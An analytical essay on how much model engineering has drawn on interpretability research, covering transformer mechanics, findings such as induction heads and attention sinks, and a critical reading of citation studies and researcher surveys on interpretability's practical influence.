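# How much mainstream model engineering has drawn on interpretability findings

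## What counts as an interpretability finding, and what counts as drawing on one

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but not what it learns. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and nobody records what any of them is for. Model engineering, the work of choosing and building a model's architecture, training procedure, compression and serving system, went ahead for years without that knowledge. Many interpretability researchers justify their work partly on the grounds that the two fields can help each other, but others doubt this. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports mounting concern that much of the field's work has had no practical effect. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach,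 Gautam and colleagues, 2024) set out to test the same criticism for natural language processing (NLP), the study of computers that handle human language. Some of the disagreement is factual, but a surprising amount is about what counts as an interpretability finding and what counts as drawing on one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces interpretability research to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks spread a concept across many units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and found edge detectors in the early layers. In 2015 Karpathy and colleagues found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks and line length. From 2016 to 2019 researchers mostly used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations (the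 numbers it computes while processing an input). Chris Olah's "Circuits" articles of 2020 introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability", and researchers in this area soon moved from studying images to studying language.

### The transformer in brief

Nearly all the language models in question are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector it received. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a normalisation step, layer $\ell$ computes

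$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Because every step is an addition, the vector after the last layer equals the original token vector plus everything the attention modules and feed-forward blocks added. Researchers can therefore ask what a single component contributed.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each module contains several heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the others and turns the scores into weights,

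$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(Q^\top K / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then adds to the residual stream a mixture of the values in those proportions. In a language model a position can attend only to itself and to what came before it.

The feed-forward block processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. Interpretability studies have often traced factual recall to this block.

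Engineers vary every one of these parts. In Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, groups of attention heads share keys and values, which saves memory. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, replaces the single feed-forward block in most layers with many, and each token uses only a few of them. The question is whether knowledge of what happens inside trained models prompted changes like these.

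### Four findings

Induction heads are one of the best-known interpretability findings about transformers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given "ABABA", it raises the probability of "B". The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came just before it. At the final "A", the second uses these records to find a "B" that followed an earlier "A", and copies it as the prediction. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2022 that such heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

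An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must put that weight somewhere even at positions where it has no useful information to retrieve.

Outlier features are dimensions of a model's activations whose values are far larger than the rest. A vector of several thousand numbers may have only a handful, in the same positions for almost every input. They make it hard to store the activations in fewer bits, because a scale wide enough for the outliers is too coarse for the other values.

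The last finding is about how models process names. A model may receive "Theodore Roosevelt" as three or four tokens, none of which identifies the man. Early layers combine these tokens so that the vector at the end of the name represents him, and later layers can use that vector to retrieve facts about him. In effect, the early layers use general-purpose computation to do a kind of dictionary lookup.

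### Broad and narrow definitions

Mosbach and colleagues classify a paper as "interpretability and analysis" (IA) if it aims at a deeper understanding of the behaviour or inner workings of language-processing systems. Their survey form gave probing, mechanistic interpretability, training dynamics and the analysis of model bias as examples. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the narrower-sounding term "mechanistic interpretability". It can mean research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network or, more loosely, any research that describes a network's internals. It can also refer to who does the research, either one particular community or, by now, everybody in the field.

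Definitions based on community produce odd results. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in that community, classed activation patching as mechanistic. This technique swaps activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. He credited it to a paper on editing facts in a model's weights, but classed that paper as not mechanistic. A definition by community is nearly useless for counting influence on engineering, because the answer would depend on researchers' personal connections.

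Definitions based on method work better, though they also disagree. Barez and colleagues require a study to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe does not meet this definition unless someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires a causal chain without unexplained gaps. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), that definition further requires an explanation to concern the network itself rather than the system around it, refer to real entities inside it, and yield testable predictions. Some researchers go further and ask for the complete path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that even the account of induction heads does not meet this standard, because it does not explain how the model recognises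 that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting "B".

Stereotype benchmarks, prompting studies, part-of-speech probes and induction heads show how much the choice of definition matters. Nangia and colleagues (2020) and Nadeem and colleagues (2021) built datasets that measure whether language models favour stereotypes. Min and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of the worked examples in a prompt affect a model's answers. Both kinds of work examine only outputs. A part-of-speech probe reads activations but does not intervene on them.

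| Work | Any analysis of models | Examines internals | Shows a causal mechanism inside | Traces the full path from input to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype datasets | yes | no | no | no |
| Study of examples in prompts | yes | no | no | no |
| Part-of-speech probe | yes | yes | no | no |
| Induction heads | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Number that count | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The same shrinkage appears in real data. Mosbach and colleagues asked researchers which IA papers had influenced their work, and 29 papers came up more than once. Only five of those (17.2 per cent) carried the theme "mechanistic interpretability", so the number of influential papers could be given as 29 or five, depending on the definition. The coders worked from titles and abstracts, so the lower count may reflect which papers use the label as much as which use the method. At the other extreme, the broad definition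 includes "broader phenomena observed during pre-training". Read literally, that would seem to admit scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's size, its data and its error. Developers have planned large training runs around scaling laws for years, so on that reading hardly any large model is untouched by interpretability, and the definition is too broad to be informative.

For the engineering question, it is most useful to draw the line at the second column of the table. An interpretability finding is then a result about how a trained network represents or processes its inputs, obtained by examining its internals. IA remains the name for the wider category. This definition includes outlier features and attention sinks, which researchers can observe without any causal experiment, and excludes benchmarks and scaling laws. Awkwardly, it also includes what an engineer learns by printing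 out activations to see why a compressed model fails, even if she has never read an interpretability paper. Whether knowledge of a model's internals shaped a design is therefore a separate question from whether that knowledge came from interpretability research.

Inconsistent terminology is a smaller problem. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the words "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. An engineering report that mentions a circuit may therefore be drawing on a tested causal claim or on a suggestive picture.

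### Grades of influence

"Drawing on" a finding is just as loose a term. Suppose a team designs a new kind of sequence model some time after the work on induction heads appears. The team could have drawn on that work in any of these ways.

- Grade 0, no contact. Nothing in the design or in the team's reasoning goes back to the finding.
- Grade 1, cited as background. The introduction mentions induction heads among the known facts about transformers. Without that sentence the model would be the same.
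- Grade 2, used to diagnose or explain a design already made. The model works, or fails, and the team looks for induction heads inside it to learn why. When the model was already a success, this is a post hoc explanation.
- Grade 3, a stated premise of the design. The team writes that transformers learn from context by means of induction heads, that earlier rivals to the transformer lacked any equivalent, and that the new component exists to supply one.
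- Grade 4, counterfactual influence. Without the finding the design would not have come when it did.

A finding's grade can rise over time. For example, a team may rebuild a component because of a grade 2 diagnosis, and the next version's design is then based on that diagnosis.

Grade 4 is adapted from Orgad and colleagues, who call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people make in response to such an insight and that "would not have been taken otherwise". A team that reads about induction heads and then builds what it was going to build anyway has taken no action in this sense, even if it cites the paper. Their definition is broader than grade 4 in one respect, since it also covers clinicians who decide whether to trust a prediction and officials who write rules. Grade 4 also takes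 timing into account. Most useful designs would probably have arrived sooner or later, so we estimate how much later they would have arrived without the finding. If two other groups were a month away from the same idea, the finding brought the design forward by a month, even if the team that published first reasoned from it at every step.

Hardly anyone who claims influence checks for this. Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at it as a transformer does. They mean in particular its "selective" updates, which let the current input determine what enters the summary. This is a claim by interpretability researchers about another team's design. To place it at grade 3, we would want Mamba's designers to give this reason themselves, and to place it at grade 4, we would need to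 know whether they or someone else would have made the updates selective anyway.

The same paper rates interpretability work by how concrete its proposed actions are and how well its authors have validated them. This scale differs from the one above because a study can propose an exact change to a model and show that the change helps without influencing any model that people use. Conversely, Orgad and colleagues rate the 2021 account of feed-forward blocks as key-value memories low on both counts, yet it helped lead later researchers to methods for editing what a model knows.

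### What each kind of evidence can establish

Citations are the easiest evidence to gather and the weakest. They show that an author knew of a finding, which is grade 1. Semantic Scholar, the database that Mosbach and colleagues used, also labels citations by purpose and marks some as "highly influential", but these labels do not show whether a paper used the cited work as a premise or as a tool. For example, a paper on reducing bias may rely heavily on a stereotype dataset only for its tests. A missing citation does not prove grade 0 either, because engineers also pick up ideas from talks and colleagues, and commercial developers publish only part of what they do.

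Grade 3 consists of stated motivations, the reasons that a technique's authors give in print for trying it. These can overstate the influence of an interpretability finding, because people write introductions after they have their results, and a direct path from insight to design reads better than months of trial and error. They can also understate it, when a team leaves out a reason that it considers obvious or would rather not share. Surveys and first-hand accounts can recover some of these unprinted reasons. But they offer only an informed guess about how progress would have gone without interpretability, because no respondent has observed that.

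Dated histories bear directly on grade 4, though they can rule it out more easily than they can prove it. If engineers were using a technique before anyone published the finding that explains it, the publication cannot have caused the technique. If the finding came first, the length of the gap matters, and so does whether other teams reached the same design. If two teams reach it within a few months of each other, one of them without using the finding, that is independent rediscovery, and it suggests that the design would have appeared at about the same time without the finding.

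Historical cases lack a comparison group, but experiments can provide one. A researcher can give interpretability findings to one group of designers, human or automated, withhold them from another, and compare the models each group produces. The results show what such findings can do under test conditions, but an experiment run in 2026 cannot show what a particular team would have built in 2022.

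## Citation studies

In *From Insights to Actions*, the main citation study of interpretability research, Mosbach and colleagues examined whether NLP researchers outside interpretability and analysis (IA) cite IA papers, and for what. IA did well on most measures, but the result most relevant to model engineering was less favorable. The researchers concluded that the most influential work in NLP cites IA findings but does not depend on them. They based this conclusion on 50 papers and a label that a machine-learning system assigns.

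### Building and labelling the graph

The authors began with the papers that ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, published from 2018 to 2023. Both conferences have had a submission track for interpretability and analysis (IA) since 2020, and 477 of the papers belong to it. The track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout those years.

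They then used Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, to find every paper that cites the starting set or is cited by it. This expanded the starting set of 9,248 papers into a graph of 185,384 papers linked by 786,376 citations. The Semantic Scholar data also included each citation's estimated purpose (background, use of a method, or comparison of results) and a yes-or-no label for whether it was "highly influential".

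Only the starting papers came with a track. To sort the other 176,000 or so, the authors trained a classifier that reads a title and abstract and picks one of eleven tracks or "Other". Its overall F1 score was 0.61. When every paper gets exactly one label, this score equals the share of correct answers, so the classifier disagreed with the real track about four times in ten. The authors reasonably reply that tracks overlap. A study that probes a translation model, for example, could go to either IA or machine translation. The classifier recognised 82 of the 105 IA papers that researchers had named in the accompanying survey.

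The authors also repeated two of their results on the starting papers alone, whose tracks they knew. In that subset, IA papers receive 2,283 citations, of which 1,437 (62.9 per cent) come from outside IA. Papers in the large language model track devote 11.2 per cent of their references to IA, against 1.3 per cent in sentiment analysis. By the classifier's labels, the efficient methods and machine learning tracks also cite IA heavily. These are the tracks nearest to engineering. But IA ranks around the middle of the tracks for the share of its citations that come from outside the track.

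### Citation success and betweenness

Average citation counts mislead because a few papers collect most of the citations. The authors therefore used the citation success index, the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year:

$$\mathrm{CSI}(A,B)=\frac{\text{pairs } (a,b) \text{ in which } a \text{ has more citations than } b}{|A|\times|B|}.$$

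Suppose three IA papers have 2, 5 and 40 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 6 and 7. Matching each IA paper with each translation paper gives nine pairs. The IA papers with 2 and 5 citations each outrank one translation paper, and the one with 40 outranks all three, so the index is 5/9, or 55.6 per cent. The IA average is more than three times the translation average, almost entirely because of the paper with 40 citations. If that paper had 4,000 citations, the index would be the same.

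For real papers from 2023, the index for IA against machine translation is 57.1 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean the groups were level. IA papers therefore come out ahead in about four of every seven comparisons. Only the ethics and large language model tracks ranked above IA that year. This suggests that IA papers are somewhat better read than most, but it is far from showing that anyone built a model differently because of them.

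Betweenness centrality measures how far a paper connects otherwise separate parts of the graph. For each pair of papers $s$ and $t$, take the shortest chains of citations that link them, and ask what fraction run through paper $v$:

$$B(v)=\sum_{s\neq v\neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}},$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest chains and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ the number that include $v$. It is usual to divide the total by the number of pairs, which makes the values tiny. The median IA paper scored $1.23\times10^{-7}$, second only to large language models at $1.95\times10^{-7}$, while the median paper in some tracks scored zero. The measure correlates only weakly with citation counts (0.328), so it does add something.

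Betweenness, a measure of how often a paper lies on the shortest citation chains between other papers, adds little information about engineering use. Suppose a translation paper and a paper on social bias both cite the same probing study in their introductions and have no other link. If one ignores the direction of citations, the probing study lies on the shortest chain between them and gains betweenness, even if neither team used it.

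The labels that record why a paper was cited are more useful here. Papers cite influential IA work most often as background, next for its methods, and least often to compare results, whereas they cite the most cited papers of all kinds most often for their methods. This fits the view that IA work informs researchers more than it gives them tools. But the difference also partly reflects where papers tend to cite findings. Researchers who use a dataset or a training method cite it in the methods section. A finding that prompts a design would more naturally appear in the introduction ("heads of this kind do such-and-such, so we tried the following"), where a program is likely to label the citation as background.

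### The hand-coded papers

To see what influential papers are about, two of the authors read the titles and abstracts of four sets of papers and assigned themes to each paper.

| Set | Papers | Commonest themes |
|---|---|---|
| IA papers named more than once in the survey | 29 | representation analysis 34%, novel method 24%, probing 24% |
| Most cited IA papers | 50 | analysis 40%, novel method 36%, evaluation 32% |
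| Most cited non-IA papers | 50 | novel model 34%, novel method 32%, novel dataset 24% |
| Non-IA papers with a "highly influential" citation to one of the ten most cited IA papers | 456 | novel method, over 33% |

The sets add up to 585, the number given in the section on influential papers. Mosbach and colleagues give 556 in the abstract, both in the paper and in the conference record. The difference equals the 29 papers from the survey, so the 556 evidently came from the citation graph.

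The 556 papers also served as a test set for the classifier, but the reported results are inconsistent. According to the appendix, 506 of the 556 are non-IA, which leaves 50 IA papers. The classifier was right on 488 and wrong on 68, with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.42. A precision of 1.0 means that all 68 errors were IA papers it failed to recognise, but there were only 50 IA papers.

The numbers fit if the coders judged 118 papers to be IA, of which the classifier had found 50. Recall is then 50/118, or 0.42, and F1 is the reported 0.60. On this reading, the classifier had put 506 papers outside IA, and the coders thought that 68 of those, more than one in eight, belonged in it. The appendix does not state this, but no other split reproduces all the figures.

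The 68 misfiled papers affect the study's most favourable finding. Over 33 per cent of the 456 non-IA papers, or roughly 150, propose a new method, and the study calls these "concrete counterexamples" to the claim that IA does not influence modelling improvements. If all 68 misfiled papers were among the 456, the share among the genuine non-IA papers would be between about 21 per cent, if all 68 proposed a method, and about 39 per cent, if none did. More seriously, a third is not obviously high. Among the 50 most cited non-IA papers, 32 per cent propose a new method, whether or not IA influenced them. Without the share for ordinary NLP papers, it is impossible to tell whether contact with IA makes a new method any more likely.

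Mosbach and colleagues name two groups of method papers, neither of which drew on a study of model internals. New techniques for in-context learning cite Min and colleagues on worked examples in prompts, and new techniques for reducing bias cite the stereotype datasets of Nangia and colleagues and of Nadeem and colleagues. These three sources appear to be among the ten IA papers in the study, because Mosbach and colleagues collected the full set of 456 papers through those ten. They do not name the other seven or separate studies of internals from studies of behaviour. The number of new methods that draw on an interpretability finding could therefore be anywhere from none to a sizeable fraction of the 150.

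Among the 50 most cited IA papers, the common themes are analysis, evaluation and explainability. Probing, which requires access to model internals, appears in 16 per cent. The 29 papers that researchers named as influences focus much more on internals, with representation analysis, probing and attention analysis all above 20 per cent. The IA work that researchers remember as formative seems rather different from the IA work that is cited most. The study counts from the most cited papers downwards, which favours datasets and behavioural studies.

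### How a citation becomes "highly influential"

The set of 456 depends on which citations Semantic Scholar marked as highly influential. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that runs the search engine, says on its product page, *Our Product*, that a machine-learning model assigns the label based on factors including how often a paper cites the work and in what context. Its help page *What are Highly Influential Citations?* refers readers to a research paper for the method.

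In *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) had an expert sort 465 citations from NLP papers into four grades, according to whether the citation mentioned related work, compared results, used the cited work or extended it. They called the last two grades "important" and the others incidental, and found that only 14.6 per cent of the citations were important. A second expert, who checked a subset, agreed with the first on that two-way split 93.9 per cent of the time.

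They then trained a classifier on features such as the number of mentions in each section, whether the two papers share an author, and whether phrases like "we follow" occur nearby. Mentions per section were the most useful single feature. Using all the features, the classifier found 90 per cent of the important citations, and 65 per cent of those it flagged were important. In a batch of 1,000 citations, 146 would be important, and the classifier would catch about 131 of these and also flag about 71 incidental ones. These figures are for the 2015 prototype, and the system now in use may do better or worse. *Incidental or influential?* (2017), an independent test of such methods, confirmed that the number of mentions predicts influence well but found that many of the other features in the literature do not.

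Semantic Scholar's label picks up dependence on tools much more readily than dependence on ideas. Its definition of "important" includes plain use, so repeated mentions of a test dataset can be enough to earn the label. A single mention counts for little. If a team bases its whole design on a finding about attention heads but cites that finding only once, in the introduction, the citation will probably get no label. Semantic Scholar also cannot assess a citation without the full text of the citing paper, and warns that some influential papers go unmarked for this reason.

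### Does 22 out of 50 show that influential work is "not driven" by IA?

Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability and analysis (IA), 22 have a highly influential citation to at least one IA paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude from this that highly influential non-IA work acknowledges IA findings but "is likely not driven by them", though the abstract omits "likely".

Taken at face value, the count hardly supports the claim that leading papers are not driven by IA. By the standard that Valenzuela and colleagues set, 22 of the 50 leading papers, or 44 per cent, use or extend something from IA. Many people would call that a lot for a subfield that got its own track only in 2020. Still, a single important reference among dozens does not mean a paper is driven by IA, and the label is often wrong. If each of the 22 had just one such citation, and 65 per cent of the labels were right,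 about 14 papers would remain. But the same doubts apply to the 456 papers that the study offers as evidence that IA shapes new methods, because they were selected using the same label. It would be inconsistent to trust the label for that result and discount it for the leading papers.

The study also gives no figure to compare with the 22, such as how many of the 50 have highly influential citations to work on machine translation or efficient methods. If the figure for each of those fields were ten, IA would look like one of the main influences on NLP.

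The 50 papers are a sample of influential academic NLP, and only a few of them resemble the engineering of a large commercial model. The study's examples are HotpotQA, a set of questions for testing models, BART, a pre-trained language model, and prefix-tuning, a way to adapt a model by training a small number of extra vectors. About a quarter of the 50 introduce a dataset, and a finding about attention heads seems unlikely to drive the collection of quiz questions. The examples date from 2018, 2020 and 2021, so some of the papers came out before most of the IA work in the graph existed. An appendix describes the set as the most cited papers of ACL and EMNLP, so the reports on Gemini and Llama 2, which the study cites as preprints, would not qualify.

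The conclusion may still be right. The purpose labels and themes both point towards it, because researchers cite leading IA papers mainly as background, and pre-training and architecture seldom appear among the work that IA influenced. The figures 22 and 28 add little to this evidence. A closer check would be to read the sentences in which the 22 papers cite IA work and note whether each paper borrows a dataset, a method or an idea. Nobody seems to have published such a check, though it would not take long.

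### A gloomier reading of the same data

Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both the 2024 study and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. In the later paper, Orgad and colleagues cite the 2024 study as showing that the impact of interpretability papers is "predominantly conceptual", because most citations do not credit them with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The 2024 study itself concluded that interpretability and analysis work has a great impact on NLP.

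The two readings are compatible if a great impact can consist of ideas and vocabulary. But the 2026 version is more specific than the data support. Nobody coded the citations for whether the citing paper credits the cited work with a change to training or architecture. The nearest evidence is the three-way purpose label, which would put both a passing mention and a citation that gives the reason for a new architecture under "background". The 2026 version is a reasonable inference from how common background citations are, but nobody measured it directly.

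Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8 per cent of submissions to the workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, had at least one reviewer who objected that the work was not actionable enough. If anything, the share would be higher for interpretability research in general, because people who submit to this workshop have presumably tried to make their work actionable.

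### Work outside the graph

The graph starts from papers at two NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out other NLP venues, the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum (two online forums where much mechanistic interpretability work first appears), and the blogs of companies such as Anthropic. Such work can still enter the graph if an ACL or EMNLP paper cites it and the database has a record of it. They argue that their survey partly compensates, since respondents named some of these posts, and that 477 IA papers are enough to show general trends.

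Citation data that leave out forums and company blogs may be enough to study trends within NLP conferences. The omission is more serious for engineering, because several of the most likely influences appeared in those sources. Anthropic published its 2021 account of the residual stream and its 2022 work on induction heads on its own website. Forums and company blogs also have readers inside the laboratories that build the largest models, some of whom rarely publish at ACL.

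No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the citation analysis for these venues. The nearest ones measure other things:

- *Position* (2026), which argues for firmer foundations in explainability research, used a language model to answer a fixed list of questions about interpretability papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. As a check, the authors did the same for 108 of 1,978 papers at ACL 2025 and 79 of 2,871 at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference. Most of the papers propose new methods. Those at ACL and CVPR more often demonstrate a concrete application. The survey covers what interpretability papers contain and does not follow them to the people who cite them.
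- *Mechanist* (2026) describes a graph of about 13,000 mechanism studies, including research blogs that academic databases do not index. Its makers sorted the studies by the object they examine, the setting and the method of analysis, as an aid to discovering new mechanisms. They did not try to measure influence, but a graph like this could serve as the starting set for someone who did.

Conventional databases would be a poor source for citation studies of mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, searched Web of Science, a standard index of journals and proceedings, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". The field's own surveys depend heavily on work that has not been formally reviewed, and Barez and colleagues print such references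 in a separate colour.

### What citations leave out

Better coverage would not cure the remaining faults, some of which exaggerate influence and some of which hide it.

Besides acknowledging a debt, authors cite work to show that they know the field, to please a likely reviewer, or to disagree. In a 2012 survey by Wilhite and Fong, mentioned by a participant in a discussion on Lemire's blog (2013), editors had pressured 20 per cent of authors to add references. The survey does not give a rate for machine learning, and nobody knows how many references to induction heads are courtesies. A citation also does not show whether a team began from a finding or looked for literature after its component worked, because in either case the team may cite the same finding in the same section.

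Interpretability research can also influence engineering without being cited. Once an idea becomes common vocabulary, people stop giving a source for it. The picture of a transformer as components that read from and write to a residual stream is a metaphor from interpretability research. It may shape which changes an engineer thinks of trying, but she is unlikely to cite anyone for it in a paper on a new normalisation layer. Direct citations also miss influence that passes through an intermediate paper. If a method for editing facts draws on a study of feed-forward blocks, and a later training technique draws on the editing method, the training paper may cite only the editing paper.

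The largest gap in citation studies is work that never becomes a paper. An engineer may inspect activations to find out why a training run went wrong, then change a setting. A company may adopt a technique from a blog post without disclosing it, or try an idea from interpretability and drop it after seeing no improvement. Citation graphs omit both the undisclosed successes, which would count in favour of interpretability's usefulness, and the failed attempts, which would count against it. Larger graphs would not help measure how often each occurs, because the people who would know have not written it down.

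## Surveys and first-hand accounts from researchers and engineers

Interpretability findings can influence model engineering without being cited, and one way to find such influence is to ask the people who would know about it. Surveys from 2024 and 2026 did this, but neither reached many people who build large models. Interpretability researchers, including some at the large laboratories, have also written and spoken about how useful their work has been.

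### Slower, but not impossible

Mosbach and colleagues ran a survey alongside their citation study. They advertised it from 19 March to 7 June 2024 through their own networks, on social media and on NLP mailing lists. Of the 138 people who answered, 61 per cent did not work on interpretability and analysis.

Two questions roughly measured counterfactual influence. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statements that the previous five years of progress in NLP would not have been possible without IA findings and that it would have been slower without them. Most thought progress would have been slower but not impossible.

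This result is weaker than it sounds, because any field that has contributed something has sped up progress a little, and the survey did not measure by how much. Someone who thought IA had saved a month and someone who thought it had saved two years could both strongly agree. Mosbach and colleagues also deliberately left "progress" undefined to capture respondents' own intuitions, so some may have had better models in mind and others a better understanding of existing ones.

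Asked about their own work, 60 per cent of respondents outside IA said IA gave them research ideas, 65 per cent said it changed their view of what models can and cannot do, and 59 per cent said it helped them explain their results. The figures for IA researchers were 91, 77 and 64 per cent. Only nine of the 138 respondents said IA did not influence their work. The median respondent outside the field "sometimes" used IA concepts, such as probing, the residual stream or induction heads, in day-to-day work.

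A research idea can become the basis of a design, which is grade 3 influence, but it can just as well lead to another analysis paper. Helping researchers explain their own results is grade 2 influence, and was almost as common outside IA as inside it.

### Engineering ranked last

Respondents also judged how important IA is to five kinds of work, with three possible answers: not important, somewhat important and very important.

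| Kind of work | Commonest answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Societal implications and bias | very important | 72% |
| Factuality, reasoning and world models | very important | 63% |
| Multilinguality and low-resource languages | somewhat important | 52% |
| Multimodal learning | somewhat important | 47% |
| Engineering for large language models | somewhat important | 47% |

For engineering, 31 per cent answered "not important", the worst result of the five, while about 22 per cent thought IA very important.

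It is unclear what respondents took "engineering" to mean. Earlier in the form, a list of research areas described engineering for large models as distributed training and inference on different hardware, training dynamics and unstable optimisation. Anyone who remembered that description was judging whether interpretability helps to keep a training run going across many chips, and may not have thought about the design of an attention layer. Interpretability may therefore matter more for architecture than the 31 per cent suggests. The form also gave the analysis of training dynamics as an example of IA, so IA and engineering overlapped.

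Asked separately why IA matters, 90 per cent of respondents chose understanding what models can and cannot do, the most common reason. Half chose improving model capabilities. "Developing novel architectures" and "making models more computationally efficient" were also options, but neither was among the four most popular.

The sample is a larger problem than the wording. PhD students made up 41.3 per cent of it. Twenty-seven respondents were industry researchers, 17 of them junior, and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. Engineering for large models is not in the published table of research areas, where the smallest area has ten people, so probably fewer than ten respondents worked on it. The low rating for engineering may well be right, but it comes almost entirely from people giving their impression of work they don't do.

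Selection probably had the opposite effect on the general questions, because people who spend 12 minutes on a form about the impact of interpretability are likely to care about it. Of the 138 respondents, 133 called it important. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their results reflect impact on research more than on industry.

### Why did the people who know IA best rate it lowest?

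Respondents who worked on IA, read more of it than of other topics, or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that people who know the field better may judge it more accurately, or that the two groups may be judging different papers, because specialists read many ordinary IA papers while outsiders mostly come across the few that became famous.

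If the second explanation is right, the outsiders may be better judges of influence on engineering. Like them, engineers mainly see the famous papers, and a field's total influence depends much more on its few best results than on its average one. But outsiders may also overestimate an idea's influence because they hear about it so often.

The specialists' low ratings deserve some weight, because people usually overrate their own field. However, respondents apparently counted as "working on IA" if they ticked a box called "Science of LMs", which also covered scaling laws and learning theory, so some of them may never have examined a model's internals. The same pattern appears when respondents are grouped by what they read and by which concepts they use, so it does not depend on that box.

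The written comments are consistent with this. Of the 42 people who said what was missing from IA, a quarter mentioned the lack of a unified picture. The next most common complaints were that the work is not useful in practice, does not improve models and does not suggest what to do. Respondents who did not find IA useful for their own work often said that a good model needs only scale and performance, and that IA is for understanding models rather than building them. One respondent objected that the questions did not compare IA with other work, since IA may have helped but the same people might have helped more by working on something else. The survey results don't show whether this is true.

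### Explanation methods in working projects

*Position*, a 2026 paper on the foundations of explainability research, includes a survey of 43 people who had used explanation methods, each of whom described one recent project. The main results exclude nine who had used only models simple enough to read directly. Of the other 34 respondents, 24 worked in academia and six in industry.

According to the paper's abstract, explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows", but the survey answers were more favourable. Fifteen of the 34 respondents said the method had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said it had helped moderately, and only one said it had not helped at all. However, 13 had trouble fitting the method into their existing workflow, 15 did not know how to check whether an explanation was good, and eight had not checked whether theirs were correct. Ease of use was the most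 common reason for choosing a method, followed by popularity.

The gap between the abstract and the answers may come from who took part. Someone who tried an explanation method once and gave up, or never tried one, had little reason to respond. *Position* acknowledges this, and also cites earlier evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. So the survey shows that some users are satisfied, but not how common they are among people who build models.

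The survey provides little evidence about model engineering. Eighteen respondents gave "debugging and model improvement" as a goal, but this was a single option, so it does not show how many found a fault, fixed one or improved a model. No question covered architecture, pretraining (the long first stage of training, on a large body of text) or compression. Most respondents (24) used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and only four used mechanistic interpretability. The survey is better suited to a hospital researcher who wants to know which measurements drove a patient's risk score than to an engineer choosing a normalisation layer.

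### Potts's replies to sceptics

Christopher Potts of Stanford University defends the field's record more directly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Anthropic organised with Goodfire, an interpretability company. One sceptical view he discusses is that recent progress came from data selection, architectures, fine-tuning and efficient inference, with no prominent role for interpretability. He calls this perception unfair and gives two replies.

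In one reply, he lists cases ranging from Zeiler and Fergus's visualisations, which led them to a better image classifier, to induction heads, which he credits with improving state space models, the family that includes Mamba. Such a list can show that interpretability has influenced engineering, but not how often, because it contains only successes. Confirming each case would also require the dates and stated reasons, which the list does not include.

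The other reply, from Potts, is much broader. He claims that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he counts this analysis as interpretability even when it is improvised and mixed with intuition and trial and error. His example is positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is in the text. Researchers found that the original scheme had limits, studied the model and its learned representations, and devised new schemes that helped make very long inputs possible.

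Under this definition, as under the broadest reading of IA, every engineer who debugs a model would be drawing on interpretability, which settles much of the argument in advance. The narrower definition used here would include part of the work on positional encodings but exclude anything that came only from seeing performance fall on long texts.

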